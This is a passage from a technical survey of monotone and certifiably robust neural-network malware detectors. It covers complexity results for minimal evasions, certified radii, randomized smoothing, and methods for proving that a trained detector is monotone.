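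*Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks, 2022) proves a similar hardness result for non-negative networks whose neurons jump from 0 to 1. The proof starts from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Each feature stands for a set and each neuron for an item. A neuron switches on if the file has any feature whose set contains that neuron's item, and the network flags the file when all neurons are on. Finding the fewest features that must be added to an empty file to get it flagged therefore solves set cover.

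They also state that the difficulty disappears for continuous activations such as the ReLU, where a greedy method finds the fewest changes. This cannot be true in general unless P = NP, because the link-counting network above uses only ReLUs and non-negative weights. The greedy method fails, for example, when a central feature is linked to three others, each of which is linked to one further feature of its own. Removing the three middle features breaks all six links. The greedy method ranks features by how far the score falls when each is removed alone, which is 3 for the center, 2 for each middle feature and 1 for each outer one. It therefore removes the center first and then all three middle features, making four removals instead of three.

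The error is in a lemma that treats each feature's influence as a fixed number multiplied by a factor that all features share. This assumption fails when a feature has different weights into different neurons. The greedy method is still useful as an attack, since the changes it finds do flip the verdict. On a network that predicts loan defaults, it changed an average of 1.8 of 28 features, so the true minimum average is at most 1.8.

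#### Bounds a defender can compute

Non-negative ReLU networks also allow an easy-to-compute lower bound on the number of removals an attacker needs. Their scores are convex, as explained earlier, so the score lies on or above its tangent at the original file. Removing a set of yes/no features can therefore lower the score by at most the sum of their slopes there. Subtracting the $k$ largest slopes from the original score gives a lower limit on the score after any $k$ removals. For a linear detector, this is the exact rule above. In the graph with the central feature, the score is 6 and the two largest slopes are 3 and 2. The score is therefore at least 1 after any two removals, so the attacker needs at least three. Combined with the greedy result, this means the minimum is three or four.

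For small $k$, a defender can try every combination. The average DREBIN app has 48 features, which gives 17,296 ways to remove three but about 6.5 billion ways to remove ten. These numbers would be larger without monotonicity, which lets the defender ignore the half-million features that an attacker might add.

Finding the fewest changes that flip a verdict is even harder for networks without sign constraints. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can approximate this number within any guaranteed factor for such networks, unless P = NP.

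### Limits on the total change

A threat model can limit the total change instead of limiting each feature separately. The *L1 distance* is the sum of the sizes of the changes, and the *L2 distance* is the square root of the sum of their squares. All inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original file form a ball.

To check a flagged file, the defender needs the lowest score in the ball. For a non-negative ReLU network, finding it is a convex minimization problem, so any local minimum is global and standard solvers handle it efficiently. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* that minimizing a ReLU network's output is NP-hard without such a restriction on the weights.

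Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, use the tangent to get a certified radius without a solver. If the network reads the features directly and flags scores above 0, the radius is

$$r = \frac{\text{score}}{\text{size of the slopes}}.$$

The "size" is the largest slope for L1 distance, the square root of the sum of squared slopes for L2, and the sum of the slopes for a box with the same limit on every feature.

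The three-input network from the corner checks scores 1.25 at $(1, 1, 0.5)$, where its slopes are 1, 2 and 0.5. The certified radii are:

- L1: $1.25/2 = 0.625$
- L2: $1.25/\sqrt{5.25} \approx 0.546$
- box: $1.25/3.5 \approx 0.357$

The last matches the exact radius found earlier. The other two are also exact here, because both neurons stay active all the way to the edge of the ball. If a neuron became inactive before the edge, the score would fall more slowly than the tangent, and the true radius could be larger.

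This certificate needs only convexity, so the first layer's weights can have any sign. Pfrommer and colleagues allow negative weights there, so some features can count as evidence that a file is benign. However, the network loses the guarantee against unlimited additions. Their certificates cover additions, removals and other changes, but only within the radius and only for the malicious class.

#### The highest score

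A defender who worries about false alarms also needs the highest score near a benign file. Convexity makes this score harder to find, but the L1 ball is still an easy case because a convex function reaches its maximum over the ball at a corner. Each corner changes one feature by $\varepsilon$. If the score is also monotone, the defender only has to check the increases, which takes $n$ evaluations for $n$ features.

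This no longer works once each feature has its own upper limit. For the link-counting network and an empty file, if the total increase allowed is $k$ and no feature can exceed 1, the highest score is the largest number of links within any set of $k$ features. Deciding whether that score reaches $k(k-1)/2$ means deciding whether some $k$ features are all linked to one another, which is the NP-complete clique problem.

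Checking robustness over an L2 ball is hard even without separate limits on each feature. The proof adds a term $M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ for each feature, with $M$ large. Each term is at most $M x_i^2$, with equality only when $x_i$ is 0 or 1. In a ball of radius $\sqrt{k}$ around the empty file, the squares add up to at most $k$, so the score is highest when exactly $k$ features are close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The link terms then turn the check into the clique problem again.

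*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that even approximating the highest output of a general ReLU network within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Wurm notes that even the proof that counterexamples can be checked quickly fails for L2 distance, because it relies on linear constraints and an L2 ball has a curved boundary.

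Das and colleagues also studied the *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which a score can change per unit of distance. It gives a cruder certified radius without calculating the slopes separately for each file. They proved that computing the constant exactly for L2 distance is hard for networks with one hidden layer, non-negative output weights and first-layer weights of either sign. The known exact methods essentially enumerate the combinations of neurons that can be on together. If the first-layer weights are also non-negative, the calculation is trivial because the slopes are largest where every neuron is on.

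#### Sigmoid hidden layers

A sigmoid at the output does no harm here, but sigmoids in the hidden layers destroy convexity. Write $\sigma$ for the sigmoid and consider

$$\text{score} = \sigma(10x_1 - 5) + \sigma(10x_2 - 5).$$

Starting from $(1, 1)$, an attacker with an L1 budget of 0.8 can reach $(0.2, 1)$ or $(1, 0.2)$, and either point lowers the score to about 1.04. The score is not convex, because it is 1.46 at the midpoint $(0.6, 0.6)$, where a convex score could be at most about 1.04. A solver that moves downhill can therefore get stuck near one low point, and there can be very many low points when there are many features. This does not affect corner checks on a box.

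### Choosing among several classes

A system that names the malware family compares outputs with one another, and, as the earlier softmax example showed, the difference between two monotone outputs need not be monotone. Suppose one feature $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the outputs for families A and B are

$$A = 1 + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad B = 2.5x.$$

At $x = 0$ the outputs for A and B are 1 and 0, and at $x = 1$ they are 3 and 2.5, so A wins at both corners. At $x = 0.5$ they are 1 and 1.25, so B wins. Checking only the corners would have falsely proved that A wins on the whole interval.

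If A's lowest value in the box is greater than B's highest, A safely wins everywhere in the box. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the usual test in verification tools, and warn that it can fail on robust inputs. For example, if $A = 2x + 1$ and $B = 2x$, with $x$ between 0 and 1, A always leads by exactly 1. But A's minimum is 1 and B's maximum is 2, so the test can't show that A wins. Subtracting the formulas before computing limits would remove the shared $2x$ and settle this case.

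No such trick works efficiently for every pair of non-negative ReLU outputs, unless P = NP. For a graph of features, let

$$A = t + M\sum_i x_i + \sum_{\text{links } uv}\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u + x_v - 1), \qquad B = \sum_i x_i + M\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1),$$

with each feature between 0 and 1. The two terms with $M$ cancel when every feature is 0 or 1, and otherwise favor A, so a large $M$ rules out fractions. B can then match A only if some $t$ features have no links between them. Finding such a group is another NP-hard problem, even though both outputs have only non-negative weights.

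Fleshman and colleagues gave each image class a separate sigmoid, but the classes still competed because the researchers then rescaled the outputs to sum to 1. A malware product can use a single monotone output to decide whether to block a file and a separate model to name the malware family. An attacker may then be able to change the family name but not the decision to block.

### Randomized smoothing

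*Randomized smoothing* certifies robustness to a limited number of changes without analyzing the network's weights. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a file and uses the majority label. If a few edits can affect only a small share of the copies, they cannot overturn a clear majority.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, applied this to MalConv by deleting each byte of a file with a fixed probability $p$, often above 99%. Suppose a share $\mu$ of the shortened copies look malicious and the detector flags a file when this share reaches $\nu$, normally one half. After $r$ edits of any kind, the share is still at least

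$$\mu - 1 + p^r,$$

because with probability $p^r$ the random deletions remove every byte involved in the edits. The certified radius is the largest whole number $r$ for which this stays at or above $\nu$.

Huang and colleagues give separate formulas for attackers who can make only some kinds of edit. With $p = 99.5\%$ and $\nu = ½$, they give these radii in bytes:

| Copies that look malicious | Insertions only | Deletions only | Any mix, including overwriting |
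|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67 | 101 | 44 |
| 90% | 117 | 321 | 101 |
| 99% | 136 | 780 | 134 |

Deletions are easier to certify than insertions here, whereas insertions are easier to certify in a non-negative network. Even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to only 138 inserted bytes at this setting.

In tests on one of the two datasets, this setting gave a median radius of 137 bytes, about 0.06% of the file's size. Accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% without smoothing. At a radius of 128 bytes, 91% of files had verdicts that were both correct and certified. Lowering the voting threshold for malware raised its median radius to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy. On the second dataset, accuracy fell by 12 points for a median radius of only 68 bytes. Because the method estimates the vote from random copies, each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

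Researchers disagree about whether a limit of 128 bytes is enough. Huang and colleagues point out that 83% of the matches made by a widely used set of antivirus signatures depended on fewer than 128 bytes. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) answer in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* that attacks on neural detectors usually add thousands of bytes. Gimenez and colleagues also reject small limits as unrealistic for malware, and they are clearly right about attacks that append content.

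#### Voting by chunk

Gibert and colleagues get much larger certified radii by cutting a file into chunks of 512 to 4,096 bytes, classifying each chunk separately and taking the majority verdict. Detection involves no randomness, so the certificate holds with certainty. They first pad each section of the program to a whole number of chunks so inserted content doesn't shift the content after it.

An inserted block of $b$ bytes affects at most $\Delta = \lceil b/z \rceil + 1$ chunks of size $z$. The file stays flagged if malicious votes outnumber benign ones by at least $\Delta$. Overwriting requires a margin of $2\Delta$, because each affected chunk can change from a malicious vote to a benign one. A file with 90 malicious and 10 benign chunks of 512 bytes has a margin of 80, so it stays flagged after an insertion of up to 40,448 bytes or an overwrite of up to 19,968 bytes.

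For MalConv with 512-byte chunks, certified accuracy was 94.9% when the inserted block was 10% of the file's size, 85.6% at 50% and 43.1% at 90%. It fell to 0 when the block was as large as the file, since the new chunks could then outvote the old ones. When the block overwrote existing bytes instead, certified accuracy fell to 0 at half the file's size.

A non-negative detector has no such limit on additions. Chunk voting could remove the limit by flagging a file if *any* chunk looks malicious, which is the same idea as MalConv's max pooling with a monotone last layer. But false alarms would become more likely as files get longer. If each benign chunk had an independent 1% chance of looking malicious, a benign file with 100 chunks would be flagged 63% of the time.

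Gibert and colleagues also attacked the byte-deletion method by adding or overwriting 10,000 bytes, which cut its accuracy from 97.8% to 73.8%. That test is probably unfair, because they report deleting only 3% of bytes, while Huang and colleagues deleted at least 90%. At 3%, the formula certifies no edits. Gibert and colleagues left non-negative MalConv out of the comparison because they could not replicate its published results.

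#### Later versions, and a possible combination

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply smoothing to extracted features instead of bytes. They divide 2,381 features into groups of about 50, set a random fifth of the groups to zero, add noise to some of the remaining features, and take a vote over 50 copies. The method targets malware that rewrites its own code, but the certificate again holds only within a limited radius.

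*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate vary with the input, for instance with its length. On language tasks, this increased the median number of certified inputs by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A few extra edits can account for an increase this large, because each one multiplies the number of possible inputs by a large factor.

Smoothing and monotonicity could also be combined. Suppose a monotone detector classifies copies of a file's feature list, with each feature deleted at random with probability $p$, and the result is decided by majority vote. Adding features to the file can only add features to the copies, so the share flagged as malicious never falls and the guarantee against unlimited additions still holds. The deletions-only formula then certifies some removals as well. With $p = ½$ and 99% of copies flagged, it covers any five removals combined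 with any additions, without solving the vertex cover problem. The detector would have to stay accurate with half its features missing, and none of these studies tested whether a monotone detector can.

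## Proving that a trained detector is monotone

Corner checks and the guarantee against additions both depend on a monotone score, but a training option called "non-negative" does not always produce one. The non-negative MalConv in the 2019 evasion contest probably had an output layer that undid the constraint, and networks trained with penalties can keep a few harmful negative weights. A defender therefore has to check the trained network. This takes one pass through the weights for some networks, but no known method is fast enough for others.

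### One proof for all files, including new ones

Monotonicity concerns every pair of feature lists with $x \le x'$, whether or not anyone has seen a file with those features, while a robustness certificate concerns one file and the permitted changes to it. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, call properties of the whole input space global and properties tied to particular data points local.

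The difference matters because malware keeps changing. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, point out that the share of test files with a certificate is informative only if future files resemble the test set, and attackers can choose files that don't. They also used an existing method, DL2, to train networks to avoid violating monotonicity near the training examples, but a later search still found violations on all three datasets.

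Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that no classifier with more than one verdict can keep its verdict under every small change to every input. If a flagged file is changed into a benign one in small steps, the verdict must flip at some step. One of their examples has a single feature and flags $x$ when $0.932x - 0.647 \ge 0$, so inputs just below and just above about 0.695 get different verdicts. This classifier is still monotone everywhere, because monotonicity forbids only flips from "malicious" to "benign" as features rise.

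Spot checks of a trained network can miss violations of monotonicity. Liu and colleagues trained a network on criminal records to predict reoffending, with a penalty for violating monotonicity in four features. For one person's record, the score rose with each of the four features when the other three stayed fixed, but it also rose when several of them were lowered together. Testing one feature at a time proves monotonicity only if the test covers every possible input.

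### Reading the signs of the weights

The proof that takes the least computation is to check the weights for negative values. If there are none and every activation function is non-decreasing, the network is monotone, by the layer-by-layer argument given earlier. Alavi and colleagues rely on this condition for their safety networks.

A slightly more general check, based on the path products described earlier, can prove that some networks with negative weights are monotone. In a ReLU network, the slope of the score in a feature is the sum of the products of the paths from that feature whose neurons are all on. If no path from the feature to the score has a negative product, the slope cannot be negative, whichever neurons are on. For example, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has two negative weights, but their product is +1, and the score rises from −1 to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1.

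The Android network of Grosse and colleagues has 40,000 paths from each feature to each output, but the defender doesn't have to list them. For a network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, it is enough to compare

$$|W_2|\,|W_1| \quad\text{with}\quad W_2 W_1,$$

where the bars replace every weight by its absolute value. Each entry on the right adds up the path products for one feature, and the entry on the left adds up their sizes. The two are equal only if no product is negative. More layers just add more matrices. (With rounded arithmetic, it is safer to record, for each neuron, whether positive or negative paths reach it.)

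If the detector ends in a two-output softmax, the check must use the difference between the outputs, as explained earlier. A feature that raises the benign output then shows up as a negative path.

#### Why the summed product is not enough

It is tempting to skip the absolute values and check only that $W_2 W_1$ has no negative entries. Liu and colleagues state the path condition correctly but then give this weaker one as sufficient. It fails for

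$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1).$$

The summed product is $2 - 1 = 1$, but the score falls from 0 at $x = -1$ to −1 at $x = 0$. The sum is the slope when both neurons are on. Between −1 and 0, only the second is on, and its path is negative. The comparison with absolute values detects the problem because its two sides, 3 and 1, differ.

Features are rarely negative, but different biases can move the dip to feature values an attacker can use. With the same weights, the score $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ falls from 0 to −1 when a yes/no feature $x$ changes from 0 to 1.

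A network that fails the path check may still be monotone. Exchanging the biases gives $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which has slope 0, then 2, then 1, and so never decreases. The weights are unchanged, so no check that ignores the biases can distinguish this network from the earlier one. Most of the networks that Liu and colleagues proved monotone by a fuller method also fail the path check. They counted paths in four of these networks and found that between 28% and 43% of the paths had negative products.

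### How hard the general check is

Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether an arbitrary ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, the same complexity class as robustness verification. The problem remains co-NP-complete with yes/no features, even if every neuron outputs only 0 or 1 and every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a short proof of the ReLU case, which again turns a 3-SAT puzzle into a network. The network $g(z)$ outputs 0 for every input if the puzzle has no solution, and reaches 1 for some input if it has one. Wurm adds one more input $t$, between 0 and 1, and computes

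$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g(z) - t).$$

If the puzzle has no solution, the output is always 0 and therefore monotone. If it has one, then for some input $z$ the output falls from 1 to 0 as $t$ rises from 0 to 1, so it is not monotone. A program that could always decide monotonicity quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

Wurm concludes that checking monotonicity "costs exactly what robustness certification costs", so the same solvers apply. This comparison is about worst cases. In practice, the solver has to compare two copies of the network over the whole range of inputs instead of searching a small box around one file. But the defender checks monotonicity only once per detector, whereas robustness certification runs once per file.

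Sigmoid networks are harder still to check, at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. The class of such problems contains co-NP and is probably larger. According to Wurm, this is why existing checkers either handle only piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks, or are not guaranteed to find an answer. Wurm calls it reasonable to respond with designs that are monotone by construction, which replace the hard check with a check of the network's form, or with training that finds and repairs violations.

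### Train, check and train again

The penalized training of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, depends on a proof about slopes. For a network with one hidden layer, the slope in feature $\ell$ is

$$\sum_i z_i\, a_i\, w_{i\ell},$$

where $w_{i\ell}$ is the weight from the feature to neuron $i$, $a_i$ is the weight from that neuron to the score, and $z_i$ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Liu and colleagues then proceed as follows:

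1. They train the network with a penalty on negative slopes, measured at 1,024 random inputs in each training step. The penalty includes a small margin, because without it the lowest slope always ended up slightly below zero.
2. A mixed-integer solver, which handles yes/no variables together with ordinary numbers, searches for the lowest slope over the whole range of inputs. Linear constraints tie each $z_i$ to the neuron's sum, which excludes on/off patterns that no input can produce.
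3. If the lowest slope is zero or more for every feature that needs the guarantee, the network is monotone. If not, they multiply the penalty by 10 and start again.

The constraints in step 2 distinguish the two networks above, which have equal weights. In the first, the solver finds an input at which only the neuron with the negative path is on, which gives a slope of −1. In the second, that neuron is on only when $x$ exceeds 1, and the other neuron is also on for those inputs.

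The solver can sometimes stop before it finds the exact minimum, because it only has to prove that the slope is at least zero.

With more hidden layers, the direct version needs a yes/no variable for every path through them. Three hidden layers of 20 neurons would need 8,000, and Liu and colleagues say that current solvers cannot handle even this small network in about an hour. They instead split the network into blocks of two layers and check each block separately. If every block is monotone, so is the whole network. But a monotone network can contain blocks that are not monotone, so the penalty in training has to push every block towards monotonicity.

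On the reoffending data, which has 13 features, checking a two-layer block with 100 neurons in its first layer took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer. But the paper predicts that exact solutions will be impractical with around 1,000 yes/no variables.

Accuracy was modestly higher than with non-negative networks, by 1.5 points on the reoffending data, 1.6 on chest X-rays and 0.1 on loan defaults. On a fourth task, predicting comments on blog posts, the typical error fell from 0.168 to 0.158. Only two to eight features in each dataset needed the guarantee.

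A faster method bounds the slopes layer by layer, much as interval propagation bounds the scores. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) reports bounding the slopes of a small network, with 64 neurons per hidden layer, in about 6 seconds, while an exact solver had not finished after 1,000 seconds. The bounds can be too loose to prove monotonicity when it holds. The researchers used the method to count the people for whom an income classifier was monotone in features such as age, so their proofs hold only around individual examples.

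### Repairing violations as they turn up

Counterexample-guided training uses a solver to find violations of monotonicity, then trains the network on them. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) search for the worst violation involving each training example. In a classification task, they give the counterexample the same label as the training example, add it to the training data and train again. The method reduced violations on test data by 62% on average and slightly improved predictions on several datasets, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network is monotone.

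They get the guarantee from a second step, at prediction time. Instead of the network's own score $f(x)$, the system reports

$$f^u(x) = \max_{x' \le x} f(x'),$$

which they call the upper envelope. For yes/no features, this is the highest score the network gives to any part of the file's feature list. Adding features only adds more parts to choose from, so the envelope is monotone whatever the network does. A lower envelope takes the minimum over everything the file could become through additions, and is monotone too.

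The upper envelope flags a file if the original detector would flag some subset of its features alone. The lower envelope flags a file only if the original detector would still flag it no matter what features were added. For a linear detector, the upper envelope sets all negative weights to zero, and the lower envelope also lowers the bias. Envelopes can therefore improve on clipping only if the detector is non-linear.

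Sivaraman and colleagues found little or no loss of accuracy, but they required monotonicity in at most three features. On a small network that predicts cars' fuel economy, searching all pairs of inputs for a violation in one feature took 48 minutes. The envelope added a few seconds per prediction, which is still slow for a filter that has to score every incoming message.

To make the solver's job easier, Francobaldi and colleagues keep the internal values of a complex network between limits set by two much simpler networks, and the solver examines only the limits. Their method reached zero violations on all nine monotonicity tasks, each with a single input. However, the solver compares two inputs, which may be equal, and treats their internal values as independent, so any gap between the limits that affects the output counts as a violation of monotonicity. If the search works as described,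 a network can pass only once that gap has closed, and the simple networks then determine the score. The paper's robustness and fairness properties avoid this problem because they allow a small difference in output.

### Verified properties for security classifiers

Chen and colleagues applied the repair idea to security. They wanted guarantees for features that an attacker can lower as well as raise, so they defined four properties besides monotonicity. Some of these properties involve *low-cost features*, which an attacker can change with trivial effort.

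- *Stability*: changing one chosen feature to any value moves the score by at most a fixed amount.
- *High confidence*: if the detector is at least, say, 98% sure that an item is malicious, changing low-cost features cannot clear it.
- *Redundancy*: to clear such an item, the attacker has to change features from every one of several low-cost groups.
- *Small neighborhood*: small changes to all features at once, relative to how much each normally varies, have a limited effect on the score.

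Their detector is a set of rules, each of which adds a number to the score when its conditions hold. One rule might apply to web pages that run at most one background task and don't use WebAssembly (a fast format for code in browsers). Decision trees are a special case. Such a detector compares each feature with only finitely many values, so a solver can cover infinitely many inputs by treating the outcome of each comparison as a yes/no variable.

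Training alternates between growing the detector and repairing it:

1. The training program adds a decision tree, without regard to the properties.
2. An integer-programming solver searches for a pair of inputs that violates one of them. In one example, it finds that a page with one background task scores higher than the same page with three.
3. The program turns the pair into a constraint on the rules' numbers, here that the rules matching the first page must not add up to more than those matching the second.
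4. It retrains the detector under all the constraints collected so far and returns to step 2. When the solver proves that no violation remains, it adds the next tree.

If the constraints contradict one another, the procedure reports failure. If it returns a detector, the properties hold for all inputs.

#### What the guarantees cost on spam and hijacked browsers

Chen and colleagues used three datasets: 4,000 web pages, half of which secretly used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency; 40,000 Twitter accounts, some of them spammers; and 422,672 links from tweets, some of them spam. They required monotonicity in all 7 features of the web pages, 6 of the 15 for the accounts and 7 of the 25 for the links.

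They based some of these choices on what an attacker would have to pay. In 6,125 advertisements on an underground forum, accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names. Accounts with more followers also cost more. They therefore required the detector's score to rise with name length and fall with follower count, so spammers have to spend money to lower it through these features.

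Each cell gives the share of malicious items detected, then the false positive rate.

| Detector | Mining pages | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 100%, 0.3% | 87.0%, 2.3% | 99.0%, 1.5% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 99.8%, 0.3% | 86.7%, 2.7% | 99.4%, 1.7% |
| Non-negative network | 99.7%, 0.2% | 78.3%, 2.5% | 98.0%, 6.9% |
| Repaired rules, monotone only | 100%, 0.3% | 83.2%, 3.2% | 96.3%, 3.5% |
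| Repaired rules, all properties | 100%, 3.2% | 81.6%, 2.4% | not tested |

If monotonicity is the only property needed, the repair method was a poor choice on the two Twitter tasks. Monotone boosted trees detected more spam than the repaired detectors, with fewer false positives. Median training times for the repaired detectors were 25 minutes, 29 hours and 3 days, while ordinary boosted trees took about a minute.

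The non-negative network did badly on the accounts and had many false positives on the links. This may be partly because the constraint applied to every feature, including those with no monotonicity requirement.

The repair method is more useful for the other properties, which no earlier method had guaranteed for all inputs. A spam-link detector with the high-confidence property caught 97.6% of spam links with 5.4% false positives, though its guarantee covers only changes to one low-cost feature at a time. Leaving out the low-cost features cut detection to 79.9%. The account detector with all five properties had a detection rate 5.4 percentage points lower than that of ordinary trees, with almost the same false positive rate.

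### Choosing a route

| Route | What the defender must trust | Cost | Monotone scores it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading signs | That the checked weights and output layer are the ones in use | One pass through the weights | Only convex ones, for ReLU networks |
| Checking paths | The same | Little more than reading signs | Some non-convex ones too, but no negative paths |
| Liu and colleagues | The solver, including its rounding | Repeated training, and a check that slows quickly as layers widen | Those built from monotone two-layer blocks |
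| Envelope of Sivaraman and colleagues | The solver, at every prediction | Seconds per file | The envelope of any ReLU network |
| Chen and colleagues | The solver and its translation of the rules | Minutes to days of training, with possible failure | Sums of rules |

However the defender proves monotonicity, the proof covers only how the score responds to feature values. Gimenez and colleagues stress that adding content to malware can still hide it if the addition lowers a feature's value.

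The solver-based methods have not been tested at the scale of a typical malware detector. None of these experiments required monotonicity in more than eight features, while DREBIN has 545,333. Liu and colleagues' solver would have to check the slope for each feature, and the random inputs in their training step would cover only a tiny fraction of the input space. They had trouble with sampling at 276 features and avoided it by compressing the features that did not need to be monotone, which would not help a detector in which nearly all features must be monotone.

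For large detectors, improving the design seems more promising than improving the solver. The Android detector MalSets, for example, uses max pooling, so the only weights whose signs matter for monotonicity are the 200 in its last layer.
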